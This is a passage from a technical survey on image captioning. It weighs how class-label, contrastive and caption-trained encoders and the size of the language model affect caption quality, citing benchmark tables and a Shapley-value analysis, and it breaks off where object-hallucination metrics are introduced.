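Encoders trained on class labels tend to give worse captions than CLIP, as NF-ResNet50 did in the linear-map experiment. A common explanation is that class labels cannot teach an encoder enough for captioning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* that predefined labels limit what an encoder represents. But CLIP also learned from far more images, which could explain much of the difference.

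### What a label leaves out

A label chosen from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information about an image, or about 10 bits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k and 14.4 bits for the roughly 21,800 classes of ImageNet-22k. A caption can carry more. In Ge and colleagues' small models, replacing a grey image with the real one lowered the best caption loss by about 1.7 bits per token. At that rate, a 20-token caption carries roughly 34 bits about its image.

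Barraco, Cornia and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of CLIP Features for Image Captioning*, illustrate their model with the caption "A cat sitting on top of a stack of books." The ImageNet-1k label for such a photograph might be "tabby", which describes the cat more specifically than the caption does but leaves out its posture, its position on the stack, the books and any titles legible on their spines.

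Now take a second photograph, of a tabby asleep under a table next to a single book. Its label is the same, so an encoder could produce identical vectors for both pictures without making the classification loss any worse. A language model would then have to give both pictures the same caption. In symbols, let $X$ be the image, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the encoder's output. With the best possible classifier on top, the average loss is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$, and

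$$H(Y \mid Z) \ge H(Y \mid X)$$

The encoder reaches the minimum if $Z$ preserves everything in the image that helps to predict the label, even if it loses everything else.

However, an encoder that preserves the whole image reaches the same minimum loss. Classification pretraining therefore allows an encoder to discard the books, but real encoders may not do so. The last layer of a classifier such as NF-ResNet50 turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores. Vision-language models leave out that layer and use vectors from before it, often one for each region of the image. The earlier layers probably have to respond to books in some way to distinguish a tabby from a bookcase, and the loss doesn't require later layers to erase that response.

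Contrastive pretraining has a similar limit, which also makes the bit count less decisive. In a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, the encoder's vector only needs enough information to match the image to one of $N$ captions, which is at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For batches of about 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, the limits are 13 and 14 bits, slightly less than for the labels of ImageNet-22k. But the wrong captions change with every batch. The books may distinguish the right caption in one batch, and the cat's posture in another. Over many batches, an encoder therefore benefits from representing a wide range of details, whereas class labels reward the same distinctions every time.

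In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, the BEIT encoder fine-tuned on class labels came close to CLIP at captioning without ever having been trained on captions. This is direct evidence that labels can teach an encoder much of what captioning requires, but BEIT had also had self-supervised pretraining, so the experiment doesn't test labels alone.

### Putting CLIP in the place of label-trained encoders

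Shen and colleagues compared three encoders with the same architecture, a convolutional network called ResNet50. They used the same captioning model for each, a Transformer trained on COCO captions without a pretrained language model. One encoder was trained on ImageNet-1k labels, another (BiT-M) on the larger set of labels in ImageNet-22k, and the third came from CLIP. Barraco and colleagues did a similar experiment with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and their own small captioning model, also trained on COCO. Both groups included features from an object detector trained on images in which people had boxed and named the objects.

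| Experiment | Encoder | Pretraining | CIDEr, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | ResNet50 | ImageNet-1k labels | 118.8 |
| | ResNet50 (BiT-M) | ImageNet-22k labels | 122.7 |
| | Object detector | Labelled boxes | 127.7 |
| | ResNet50 (CLIP) | Image-text pairs | 127.9 |
| Barraco and colleagues | ViT-B/16 (DINO) | Images alone | 101.1 |
| | Object detector | Labelled boxes | 111.4 |
| | ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 115.2 |
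| | ViT-B/16 (CLIP) | Image-text pairs | 119.9 |

CLIP did better than the label-trained encoders in both experiments, by 9.1 points over the ImageNet-1k ResNet50 and by 4.7 points with ViT-B/16. The captioning model stayed the same within each experiment, so these differences must come from the encoders. But the encoders differed in the amount of training data as well as the kind of supervision. ImageNet-1k has about 1.3 million images and ImageNet-22k about 14 million, while CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

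Training on a broader set of labels and more images, as BiT-M was, closed 3.9 points of the 9.1-point gap. The same change hardly helped with question answering. Pythia, a question-answering model, reached 63.2 per cent accuracy on the VQA v2.0 benchmark with the ImageNet-1k encoder, 63.5 with BiT-M and 65.6 with CLIP.

The object detector almost matched CLIP's ResNet50 on COCO, although it too had learned from fixed lists of labels, and from far fewer images than CLIP. Perhaps ordinary classification is limited mainly by giving each image only one label, rather than by drawing labels from a list. However, the detector's training images closely resembled COCO's, which probably helped. When Barraco and colleagues tested their COCO-trained models on the NoCaps images least like COCO, the detector scored 34.5, the label-trained ViT-B/16 scored 51.5 and CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 57.1.

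Architecture made as much difference as the type of pretraining. The CLIP encoders in Shen and colleagues' captioning experiment scored between 123.1 and 134.2. The lowest score, almost the same as BiT-M's, was for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that divides images into coarse patches of 32 by 32 pixels. That score also depends on how the experiment was set up. In a preprint of the paper, Shen, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the same encoder a score of only 58.0. The change between versions is about seven times as large as the gap between CLIP and the ImageNet-1k encoder, which is a good reason not to rely on any single comparison.

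Another result from Barraco and colleagues suggests that the amount of data may matter more than whether it consists of labels or captions. They tested SLIP, an encoder trained, like CLIP, on captions, but with an added self-supervised objective and only about 15 million images. The results below are for ViT-B/16, after they trained the captioning model further to raise its CIDEr score directly.

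| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Approximate number of images | CIDEr, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and self-supervision (SLIP) | 15 million | 125.8 |
| Class labels | 14 million | 126.2 |
| Captions (CLIP) | 400 million | 132.7 |

With similar numbers of images, captions had no advantage over labels. Barraco and colleagues attribute SLIP's lower score to its smaller training set. The comparison is imperfect because people chose the ImageNet labels carefully, whereas SLIP's captions came from the web and often describe their pictures poorly. The two encoders were also trained differently. Still, the result shows that CLIP's lead over label-trained encoders could come largely from scale.

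The same problem affects DINO, the self-supervised encoder in the comparison. It scored 14.1 points below the label-trained ViT-B/16 in the first table, but it was trained on only the 1.3 million images in ImageNet-1k.

### Writing captions or matching them

Besides contrastive pretraining, an encoder can also learn from captions by feeding its output to a text decoder that writes them. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared encoders trained in these two ways. Both kinds learned from the same billion image-text pairs, at the same resolution and with about the same compute. The main comparison used ViT-B/16 encoders, and none of the encoders learned from class labels.

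One version, Cap, predicts a caption word by word. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the decoder can guess later words partly from earlier ones, so the encoder may learn less from the later ones. After "A cat sitting on top of a stack of", for example, "books" is fairly likely even without the image. A second version, CapPa, therefore hides all the words from the decoder for 75 per cent of the training examples and has it predict every word at once from the image alone.

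After pretraining, Tschannen and colleagues froze the encoders and attached new decoders. One was a Transformer trained from scratch on captioning, question answering and classification. The other was T5, a pretrained language model, which they also froze except for the cross-attention layers that bring in information from the image.

| Frozen ViT-B/16 encoder | CIDEr, COCO, new decoder | CIDEr, COCO, frozen T5 |
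|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, batches of 16,000 | 116.3 | 110.6 |
| Cap | 117.5 | 119.7 |
| CapPa | 117.9 | 118.7 |

With a decoder that could adapt fully to the encoder, CapPa's advantage on COCO was only 1.6 points, within the variation between runs. With T5 it was 8.1 points. Both comparisons used the same encoders, so the vectors held the same information and only the decoder's ability to use it changed. The contrastive encoder apparently held much of what a caption needs, but in a form that was harder for a mostly frozen language model to use.

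That may also help explain why label-trained encoders did relatively well in Barraco and colleagues' experiment. Their captioning model was trained to use each encoder's vectors, whereas GPT-J was frozen and connected to the encoder only by a linear map. An encoder that does much worse than others with a frozen language model may therefore still have learned the content.

CapPa's advantage was smaller when Tschannen and colleagues used a frozen GPT-2 instead of T5, with a small connector that gave it 32 image tokens. T5 had received the image through cross-attention, as had the decoder used to pretrain the caption-writing encoders. This similarity may explain part of those encoders' advantage with T5.

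The gap is larger on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from a subtly wrong one. In one category, the wrong caption swaps two elements of the correct one, much like changing "a cat on books" to "books on a cat". Cap chose correctly 84.0 per cent of the time and the contrastive model 63.2 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Contrastive pretraining often does not require a model to represent such relations, because a batch of random captions rarely contains the same objects arranged differently. But the test used Cap with its decoder and the contrastive model with its text encoder, so the weakness could lie in how the contrastive model represents sentences rather than images.

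Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) more recently compared contrastive and caption-writing encoders in *Let ViT Speak*. Their encoder, GenLIP, is a single transformer that takes in image patches followed by a caption and learns to predict the caption's words. After training, they discard the parts that handle text and use the rest as an image encoder. They trained three encoders on 2 billion samples from the same collection: GenLIP, a contrastive SigLIP encoder, and OpenVision 2, which learns through a separate text decoder. They then froze each encoder and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to work with it.

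SigLIP, OpenVision 2 and GenLIP differed little in captioning. Their CIDEr scores were 70.6, 71.0 and 71.1 on COCO, and 76.2, 76.3 and 78.7 on NoCaps. GenLIP's clearest gains were in answering questions about documents and charts, such as those in ChartQA, where it scored 35.0 against SigLIP's 26.1. The small differences in captioning are consistent with Tschannen and colleagues' results for a decoder that could adapt to the encoder.

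### The same images with and without captions

Studies that compare CLIP with DINO usually use the released encoders, which differ in both supervision and data. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained their own versions of both on the same 10 million web images. Both encoders were ViT-B/16 networks, trained at the same resolution for 20 passes through the data. DINO learned from the images alone, while CLIP also received their captions.

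CLIP and DINO were about equally good at predicting ImageNet labels, with linear probes reaching 65.8 and 66.4 per cent accuracy respectively. CLIP was usually better at finer distinctions. It scored 74.7 per cent against DINO's 54.1 on car models and 52.3 against 43.0 on bird species, though DINO was slightly better on flowers. Training on web captions may have helped CLIP because they often name the particular car or bird. Encoders with similar ImageNet scores can still differ in ways that matter for describing a picture precisely.

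Liu and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO by looking for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to group images by object type or by the text they contained, while DINO placed more weight on colour and visual style.

They then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, trained the two models in the same way, and tested them on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions. On the sets that involved reading text, the model with CLIP scored 47.5 per cent and the one with DINO scored 40.0. Their scores were nearly equal on general questions (46.2 with CLIP and 46.0 with DINO), reasoning (41.2 and 41.5), and documents and charts (33.2 and 33.1). Captions therefore seem to help an encoder represent written text, which is one of the things class labels ignore.

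The ties are harder to interpret. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and neither model did well on documents and charts. Liu and colleagues also used the same questions to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. They note that results may change with billions of images.

They also did not measure captioning. To choose the right answer from a list, a model needs only enough information to rule out the others, but to write a caption it has to name things without a list. Krojer and colleagues' frozen language models produced much worse captions with DINOv2 than with CLIP, but those encoders were trained on different data. The two studies therefore don't show whether an encoder trained on images alone would still be worse for captioning if the training data were equal.

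### Starting from a language model

Several experiments started an encoder's training from a pretrained language model, and none produced a better encoder.

Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder, which normally starts from random weights, with a frozen Vicuna-7B. The resulting image encoder averaged 40.5 per cent on their question sets, compared with 41.4 per cent for the usual setup. Tschannen and colleagues trained Cap with a frozen T5 as its decoder and tested the image encoder on ImageNet with ten labelled examples per class. Accuracy fell from 48.7 to 42.8 per cent, but recovered to 48.6 per cent when they trained T5 as well.

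Fang and colleagues built an image encoder using the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They trained it on a billion image-caption samples, starting either from Qwen3's pretrained weights or from random ones. As before, they then froze the encoder and connected it to a separate language model.

| Benchmark | Started from Qwen3-0.6B | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr, NoCaps | 81.6 | 81.7 |
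| CIDEr, COCO | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| CIDEr, TextCaps | 116.9 | 116.4 |
| OCRBench (text reading) | 29.5 | 36.0 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 54.8 | 56.0 |

Fang and colleagues think the pretrained weights encourage a shortcut. A language model can already predict many of a caption's words from the words before them, so it can reduce the training loss without learning to extract much from the image. The model that started from random weights lacked this knowledge and had to rely more on the image. As evidence, they show that the Qwen-initialised model, while writing captions, paid most attention to the text prompt and little to the image, whereas the randomly initialised one paid much more attention to the image.

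These attention patterns fit the explanation but don't rule out others. For example, weights that suit text may be a poor starting point for processing pixels. That would not explain Tschannen and colleagues' result, because they used T5 only as the decoder and the image encoder was a separate network. A shortcut could explain both results, although a frozen decoder may also have hindered training in other ways.

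The effect on captioning was small. The two versions scored nearly the same on NoCaps and TextCaps, and differed by 1.8 points on COCO. Most of the difference in the average score came from tasks that involve reading text. Language pretraining may still be very useful in the part of the model that writes the caption, which Fang and colleagues did not vary in this experiment.

### How far the case against labels holds

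The comparisons differ greatly in what they held equal.

| Comparison | Amount of data | Labels or text | Resolution | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, labels and CLIP | Unequal | 1,000 or about 21,800 labels; free text | Unclear | Nearly equal (ResNet50) |
| Barraco and colleagues, labels and CLIP | Unequal | Fixed labels; free text | Unclear | Equal (ViT-B/16) |
| Tschannen and colleagues, writing and matching captions | Equal | Same text | Equal | Equal encoders |
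| Liu and colleagues, CLIP and DINO | Equal | Captions; none | Equal | Equal |
| Fang and colleagues, contrastive and caption-writing | Equal, apart from a short extra stage | Same text | Different training schedules | Similar size, different designs |
| Fang and colleagues, pretrained and random start | Equal | Same text | Equal | Equal |

The amount of training data differed most in the experiments that compared labels with captions directly, but these experiments do show that classification pretraining at the scale of ImageNet gives worse captions than CLIP does. The loss is fairly small when the captioning model can adapt to the encoder, about 4 per cent of the CIDEr score in Barraco and colleagues' experiment and 7 per cent in Shen and colleagues'. Classification pretraining alone is therefore enough to produce a reasonable caption, but not to match CLIP.

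The experiments do not show that class labels themselves cause the weaker captioning. Testing this would require training two encoders of the same architecture on the same images, one with class labels and the other with captions, and comparing the captions produced with each. Ideally, the number of labels per image would vary too, since the object detector's score suggests that several labels are much better than one. The distinction between labels and captions is also not sharp. SuperClass, an encoder that Fang and colleagues mention, learns by classification but uses text tokens as its classes.

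There is even less evidence that training on labels falls short because labels leave out counts, relations and text, the weakness the cat photograph illustrates. If that were the reason, CLIP's advantage should be largest in those parts of a caption. But in Merullo and colleagues' experiment, much of CLIP's measured advantage over NF-ResNet50 was in naming objects, which is what labels teach. The CIDEr scores from the other experiments combine all parts of a caption into one number. Liu and colleagues' text-reading result comes closer to testing the idea, but it concerns question answering and compares CLIP with an encoder trained without labels.

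## Changing the language model while the encoder stays the same

If captions improve when only the language model changes, the new model must be using the encoder's vectors better or wording the result better. Few studies have tested this with captions. The most thorough study of changing the language model scored answers to questions instead, but it controlled the language models' training data much more closely than the captioning studies do.

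### Language models trained from scratch

Released language models usually differ in size, training text and training method at once, so comparing two of them rarely shows which difference mattered. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, avoided this problem by training their own. They used five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained each on different amounts of web text, from 0 to 100 billion tokens. With 0 tokens, the language model began its visual training with random weights. To compare kinds of text, they mostly used 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, with text from 16 sources, including code, mathematics, law, literature and writing about food.

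Han and colleagues then gave each language model the same visual training with the same encoder, MetaCLIP-B/16, a contrastive encoder similar to CLIP. They first trained only the connector, on a million image-caption pairs, and then fine-tuned the model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with images. They wanted to measure what they call visual priors, abilities that help with visual tasks and that a language model acquires from text before it receives any images.

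All 16 of Han and colleagues' benchmarks test question answering. Even the scores labelled "COCO" are for questions about COCO photographs, not captions. They sorted the benchmarks into four groups: general questions about pictures, questions that need scientific or mathematical knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions about things like counting and spatial layout.

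Average scores rose with the size of the language model and with the amount of text, but the pattern varied by type of question. General and knowledge scores improved steadily with both. Scores on questions about text and charts depended far more on model size than on the amount of text. On vision-centric questions, the small models soon stopped benefiting from more text, while the largest ones kept improving.

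The kind of text mattered too. When Han and colleagues trained a separate model on each source, the best vision-centric scores came from models trained on text that was heavy in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, or rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. They then used another language model to label passages as reasoning or visual description, and varied the share of each. Scores rose until reasoning made up about 75 per cent of the text. A little visual description helped, but adding more made almost no difference.

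The best training mixture in a later search had about 60 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description. It averaged 32.7 per cent on the benchmarks and the worst averaged 30.7 per cent, so the choice of mixture had only a small effect. The effect may differ for captions, because training on many descriptions of scenes gives a model more examples of the kind of sentence a caption needs.

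### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues conclude that language models learn two largely separate visual abilities from text, a reasoning prior and a perception prior. The reasoning prior comes mainly from reasoning-heavy text and helps with knowledge and vision-centric questions. The perception prior helps with general questions and questions about text and charts. It seems to come from training on varied text, since web pages were the best single source for it.

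The correlations behind this division are weak. Across 105 models with 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.37 between general scores and scores on text and charts, and 0.33 between knowledge and vision-centric scores. Han and colleagues call these correlations moderate, but a model's rank in one group accounts for only 14 per cent of the variation in its rank in the other for the first pair, and 11 per cent for the second. Correlations between the perception groups and the reasoning groups were very weak or slightly negative, as one would expect if the abilities were separate. But noise could also have lowered them, because many of the models differed by only a point or two and all the runs used one random seed. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundary between perception and reasoning is not always clear. For example, they classify counting objects as reasoning.

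Han and colleagues got better evidence by pairing three encoders (MetaCLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder) with language models trained on different proportions of reasoning text. As that proportion increased, scores on reasoning-heavy questions rose in nearly the same way with all three encoders, while scores on perception questions followed a different pattern with each. This suggests that a language model reasons about equally well with any encoder's vectors, but that its success at perception depends on the encoder. However, Han and colleagues also found that models can sometimes answer questions from the wording alone, and reasoning scores would rise similarly across encoders if the better language models were doing this more often.

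Han and colleagues also removed examples from the visual training. Another model had classified 1.8 million of 5 million image examples as perception, 0.6 million as reasoning and the remaining 2.6 million as other. Removing the perception examples lowered scores most on general tests and on tests with text and charts. Removing the reasoning examples lowered scores only slightly on those tests and modestly on the other two groups of tests. Han and colleagues infer that perception depends more on visual training, whereas reasoning comes mainly from text.

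This comparison is uneven because three times as many perception examples as reasoning examples were removed. The labels are also odd, because the sorting instructions defined perception questions as those that require "visual speculation or interpretation" and put most standard questions, including visual analysis, among the others. Many ordinary questions about what a picture shows may therefore have stayed in the training data throughout.

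Finally, Han and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language tasks, with about 33 per cent reasoning text. The other used a mixture meant to balance language and vision, with about 52 per cent. The table gives their percentage accuracy after visual training.

| Question group | 33% reasoning text | 52% reasoning text | Gain |
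|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | 2.67 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | 2.14 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | 0.67 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | 0.28 |

The model with more reasoning text did better in every group, but its largest gains were on perception questions. If perception and reasoning depended on separate priors, the largest gains should have been on reasoning questions. The new mixture also contained less web text and less visual description, so neither of those explains the gains. The model may have been better at language overall, since it predicted ordinary text more accurately than the other model and scored slightly higher on language benchmarks.

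### What carries over to describing a picture

Captions rely mostly on what Han and colleagues count as perception. To describe the horse with its load of hay, a model must recognise the horse, the hay, the people and their arrangement, but it need not solve a problem in several steps. The steady gains from reasoning text may therefore matter less for captions than for the benchmarks.

Han and colleagues' closest test to captioning uses multiple-choice questions about which object or scene is present in each of 1,861 images. Among the models trained on a single source of text, the one trained on web pages did best. Its lead was clearest for objects that filled less than 60 per cent of the image. Every model used the same encoder, so the training text must have affected how well they identified what was in the images. Han and colleagues suggest that web pages mention a wider range of things,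 including small details that other text leaves out.

In *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect without training the language model on images. They froze DINOv2 and a series of language models, and trained only a linear map that placed the name of each class near images of it. On classes not used in training, average accuracy was 14.2 per cent with BERT-Large, an older language model, and 42.8 per cent with Gemma-2 9B, but only 4.5 per cent when arbitrary codes replaced the names. Across language models, accuracy correlated at 0.77 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Better language models apparently represent more accurately which things resemble each other, and this helps to match an unfamiliar image to the right name. However, the task was to choose from a list of classes,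 and the language models did not generate any text.

Training on more reasoning text also made Han and colleagues' models write more. When asked to explain their answers, models trained only on code reasoning wrote more than six times as much as models trained on none. Another language model judged only 9.5 per cent of these explanations to be sound, compared with 4.5 per cent without the code reasoning. A longer image description could likewise make a model seem more capable without being more accurate.

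### Captions from small and large language models

*One More Glance with Sharp Eyes* (Song, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by replacing the language model in LLaVA-1.5 with OPT-125M, which is 56 times smaller than the usual 7-billion-parameter model. OPT-125M writes poorly on its own: when asked what to eat for a snack, it produced "We eat for snack" and then repeated itself. Song and colleagues kept the CLIP encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model on captions. They later did the same with two larger language models.

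| Language model | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, detailed captions | CAPTURE, detailed captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 129.6 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 133.7 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 137.4 | 57.3 | 52.7 |

On COCO's one-sentence captions, the largest language model scored only 6 per cent higher than the smallest. Song and colleagues conclude that factual captioning does not need much of the complex reasoning that large language models offer. This seems right for short captions, at least when the language model can be trained on thousands of examples of the same style. With that training and CLIP's vectors, even a model that is poor at conversation can write captions such as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard".

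Detailed captions benefited more from a larger language model. CIDEr rose by 41 per cent, but it is poor at ranking detailed captions, and some of the reference captions were machine-written, so part of the gain may come from imitating their style better. CAPTURE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions, rose by 15 per cent. Comparing the two OPT models isolates the effect of size better, because LLaMA-2-7B comes from another family and Song and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. CAPTURE still rose by 3.1 points between the OPT models.

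Some of the small model's mistakes show what a larger one can add. It described a map of Honduras as a map of Mexico, while the standard LLaVA-1.5 identified the country and named two of its cities. It also described a pair of Dr. Martens as black leather boots, which is correct but less specific. Both models use a frozen CLIP encoder, so the small model's mistakes probably don't mean the encoder missed the relevant details. However, LLaVA-1.5 also had different visual training, which included reading text in images. It may also have known the cities from its text training without reading them on the map.

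A larger language model can also lower CIDEr scores. In *One Patch to Caption Them All*, Bianchi, Pacini and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to reconstruct COCO captions from the captions' text vectors. They then had each model caption images using vectors from the same frozen encoder. CIDEr fell from 69.2 with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 57.9 with Qwen3 (1.7 billion), while CLIPScore rose slightly, from 72.8 to 73.7. Bianchi and colleagues think the larger models varied their wording more, which CIDEr penalises.

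The design also gave the larger models little opportunity to do better. To caption a whole picture, Bianchi and colleagues averaged the vectors of all its patches into one. Unlike LLaVA's language model, a language model that receives a single vector cannot compare parts of the picture, however capable it is.

Human judgements of long captions give clearer evidence that a larger language model helps. For *PaliGemma 2*, Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) combined the same SigLIP encoder with Gemma 2 language models of different sizes and fine-tuned the results on detailed descriptions. People judged that the image did not support 28.4 per cent of the sentences written with the 2-billion-parameter language model, compared with 20.3 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter one. The descriptions were almost equally long, at about seven and a half sentences, so the larger model did not reduce its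 errors by writing less.

However, Steiner and colleagues trained the encoder together with the language model, so the two encoders started out the same but diverged during training. A larger language model may have improved the encoder as well as making better use of its vectors. The result shows that a larger language model can lead to more accurate captions, but not that the language model alone caused the improvement.

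Among their other results, captions in 35 languages improved more with a larger language model than with higher image resolution, presumably because the difficulty lay partly in the languages. Resolution mattered more for tasks involving documents, charts and screens. On TextCaps, whose captions often require reading text in the picture, the best validation score rose from 136.5 to 145.4 and then to 150.9 as the language model grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. For chest X-ray reports, the metrics conflicted, as they did for Bianchi and colleagues' captions. Replacing the smallest language model with the 9-billion-parameter one lowered CIDEr from 19.9 to 17.4 but raised a score for correct medical findings from 28.8 to 29.5.

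Comparisons of released models are less informative, because other parts may change along with the language model. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) measures how much of the information needed for other tasks is kept in a caption. Larger models in a family tended to keep more, but the smallest Qwen3-VL model tested (2 billion parameters) did best on text in images. In *MUNIChus* (2026), a benchmark of news captions, the 32-billion-parameter version of Aya Vision did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version in most languages.

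### Which part to train

Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared language models for video captioning in *Pretrained Image-Text Models are Secretly Video Captioners*. They adapted BLIP-2, an image captioning model whose connector compresses each image into 32 tokens. On MSR-VTT, a set of short video clips, Flan-T5-XL with 3 billion parameters earned a higher CIDEr score than OPT-2.7B or Vicuna-7B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized language models suit video captioning best.

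Size probably doesn't explain this result. OPT-2.7B and Flan-T5-XL are almost the same size but differ in architecture and training. Vicuna-7B reached its best score after only five passes through the 6,513 training clips and then began to overfit, so it might have done better with more data. It did slightly better than Flan-T5-XL on another set of clips, MSVD. On questions about the MSR-VTT clips, the order was again Flan-T5-XL (23.9 per cent accuracy), Vicuna-7B (20.2 per cent) and OPT-2.7B (16.5 per cent).

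Zhang and colleagues also varied which parts they trained. On MSR-VTT, CIDEr was 73.6 when they trained only the connector, 73.0 when they also trained the language model, and 68.4 when they trained everything, including the encoder. On MSVD, training everything scored highest and training only the connector scored lowest. These results measure which parts benefit from further training, not how much each part contributes. An encoder that already supplies good vectors may contribute a great deal and still get worse when retrained on a few thousand clips.

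### Why credit need not add up

How much a better language model improves captions can depend on the encoder, and vice versa. To measure this, an experimenter needs four models, one for each pairing of a weak or good encoder with a weak or good language model. The table gives two sets of invented CIDEr scores for such an experiment.

| Combination | Invented example A | Invented example B |
|---|---|---|
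| Both parts weak | 5 | 5 |
| Good encoder only | 20 | 32.5 |
| Good language model only | 5 | 17.5 |
| Both parts good | 45 | 45 |

In example A, improving the language model gains nothing with the weak encoder and 25 points with the good one. Improving the encoder gains 15 points with the weak language model and 40 with the good one. Two research groups could therefore run careful experiments on the language model and reach opposite conclusions only because they chose different encoders.

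The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over the two orders in which the parts could improve. For the 40-point gain in example A, the shares of the encoder ($\phi_E$) and the language model ($\phi_L$) are

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(20-5)+(45-5)\big] = 27.5$$

$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5-5)+(45-20)\big] = 12.5$$

The language model adds nothing on its own, even though its share of the 40 points is 12.5. That share is half of the 25 points that appear only when both parts are good, which the method splits equally by rule. Example B gives the same shares, although there the language model adds 12.5 points with either encoder. Someone who saw only the shares could not tell whether a better language model would help with a weak encoder.

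The shares also depend on the scale. In example A, the encoder's share of the gain is 69 per cent when measured in CIDEr points, but 82 per cent when measured in the logarithm of CIDEr, which counts doubling a low score as much as doubling a high one. The shares also depend on which weak parts are used for comparison. If the weak encoder had random weights, the good encoder would look responsible for nearly all of the gain, since hardly any language model could write a useful caption with the random one.

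Han and colleagues tested three encoders, and the gain from better text on reasoning questions was nearly the same with each, which resembles example B. Their perception results differ, and captions depend more on perception. *Perception Encoder* (2025) includes caption scores for many encoders paired with two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models are capable and similar in size, so comparing them reveals little about what happens with a weak one.

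Song and colleagues report three of the four scores for detailed captions. When the model revised its first draft, OPT-125M had a CIDEr score of 33.0 with DINOv2 and 43.3 with CLIP, and LLaMA-2-7B had 61.7 with CLIP. They do not report a score for LLaMA-2-7B with DINOv2. The encoder's Shapley share of the total gain would be 68 per cent if that score were 33.0, the same as OPT-125M's, and 36 per cent if it were 51.4, in which case the gains from changing the encoder and the language model would simply add up.

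## Taking the image away: how much of a caption the language model can guess

A language model given no image can still write a plausible caption, and some of its words will fit the image by luck. Comparing its predictions with and without the image shows which words it could have guessed and which depended on the image.

### The gain from the image, word by word

Let $c$ be a caption and $x$ an image. Then

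$$\log_2 p(c \mid x) = \log_2 p(c) + \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)}$$

The first term on the right is what the language prior contributes, and the second is the gain from the image, in bits. The total gain is the sum of the gains for each word $w_t$ (strictly, each token), given the earlier words $w_{<t}$:

$$g_t = \log_2 \frac{p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x)}{p(w_t \mid w_{<t})}$$

A gain of one bit means the image doubled the word's probability. The table gives a worked example for the caption "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", using invented probabilities.

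| Word | Probability without the image | Probability with the image | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| wave | 0.05 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| surfboard | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The image makes "wave" 16 times as likely but "surfboard" only 1.5 times as likely. If an observer starts out 50 per cent confident that the model uses the image at a given word, then by Bayes' rule seeing "wave" in the caption should raise that to 94 per cent, and seeing "surfboard" only to 60 per cent. After "riding a wave on a", the model would usually write "surfboard" even if the photograph showed a bodyboard.

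The gain for "surfboard" is small because "wave" had already made the word likely, so it doesn't show that the surfboard was hard to see. In "a man on a surfboard riding a wave", most of the gain would probably go to "surfboard" instead. The gain for each word therefore depends on the order of the words.

Gains measured in real models show the same pattern. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) used LLaVA-1.5 7B, after its first stage of training, to score one fixed text about a cat with different pictures. The score was 0.923 with a matching picture, 0.409 with a cat of the wrong colour and −0.520 with a dog, which made the text less likely than having no image. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) gives an example from a visual story in which the picture made "hut" much more predictable but left "bad" and "sleeping" fairly surprising.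 The picture did not explicitly show the sleeping.

Some studies instead compare the model's uncertainty about the next word with and without the image. *VIG* (2026) subtracts the entropy of the model's predictions with the image from their entropy without it. This can miss a change in which word the model predicts. If a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 for a banana without the image, and "blue" 0.9 when the image shows a blue one, the entropy may be the same in both cases. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole probability distribution shifts and would detect the change.

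The blind probability is also hard to obtain. In the formula, $p(c)$ is an average over all the images the model might have received. A model given a grey square or no image tokens may predict worse than that average, as the grey-image losses in Ge and colleagues' experiment suggest.

### Captions that name absent objects

A strong prior can put things into a caption that are not in the picture. To measure this, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which has two versions:

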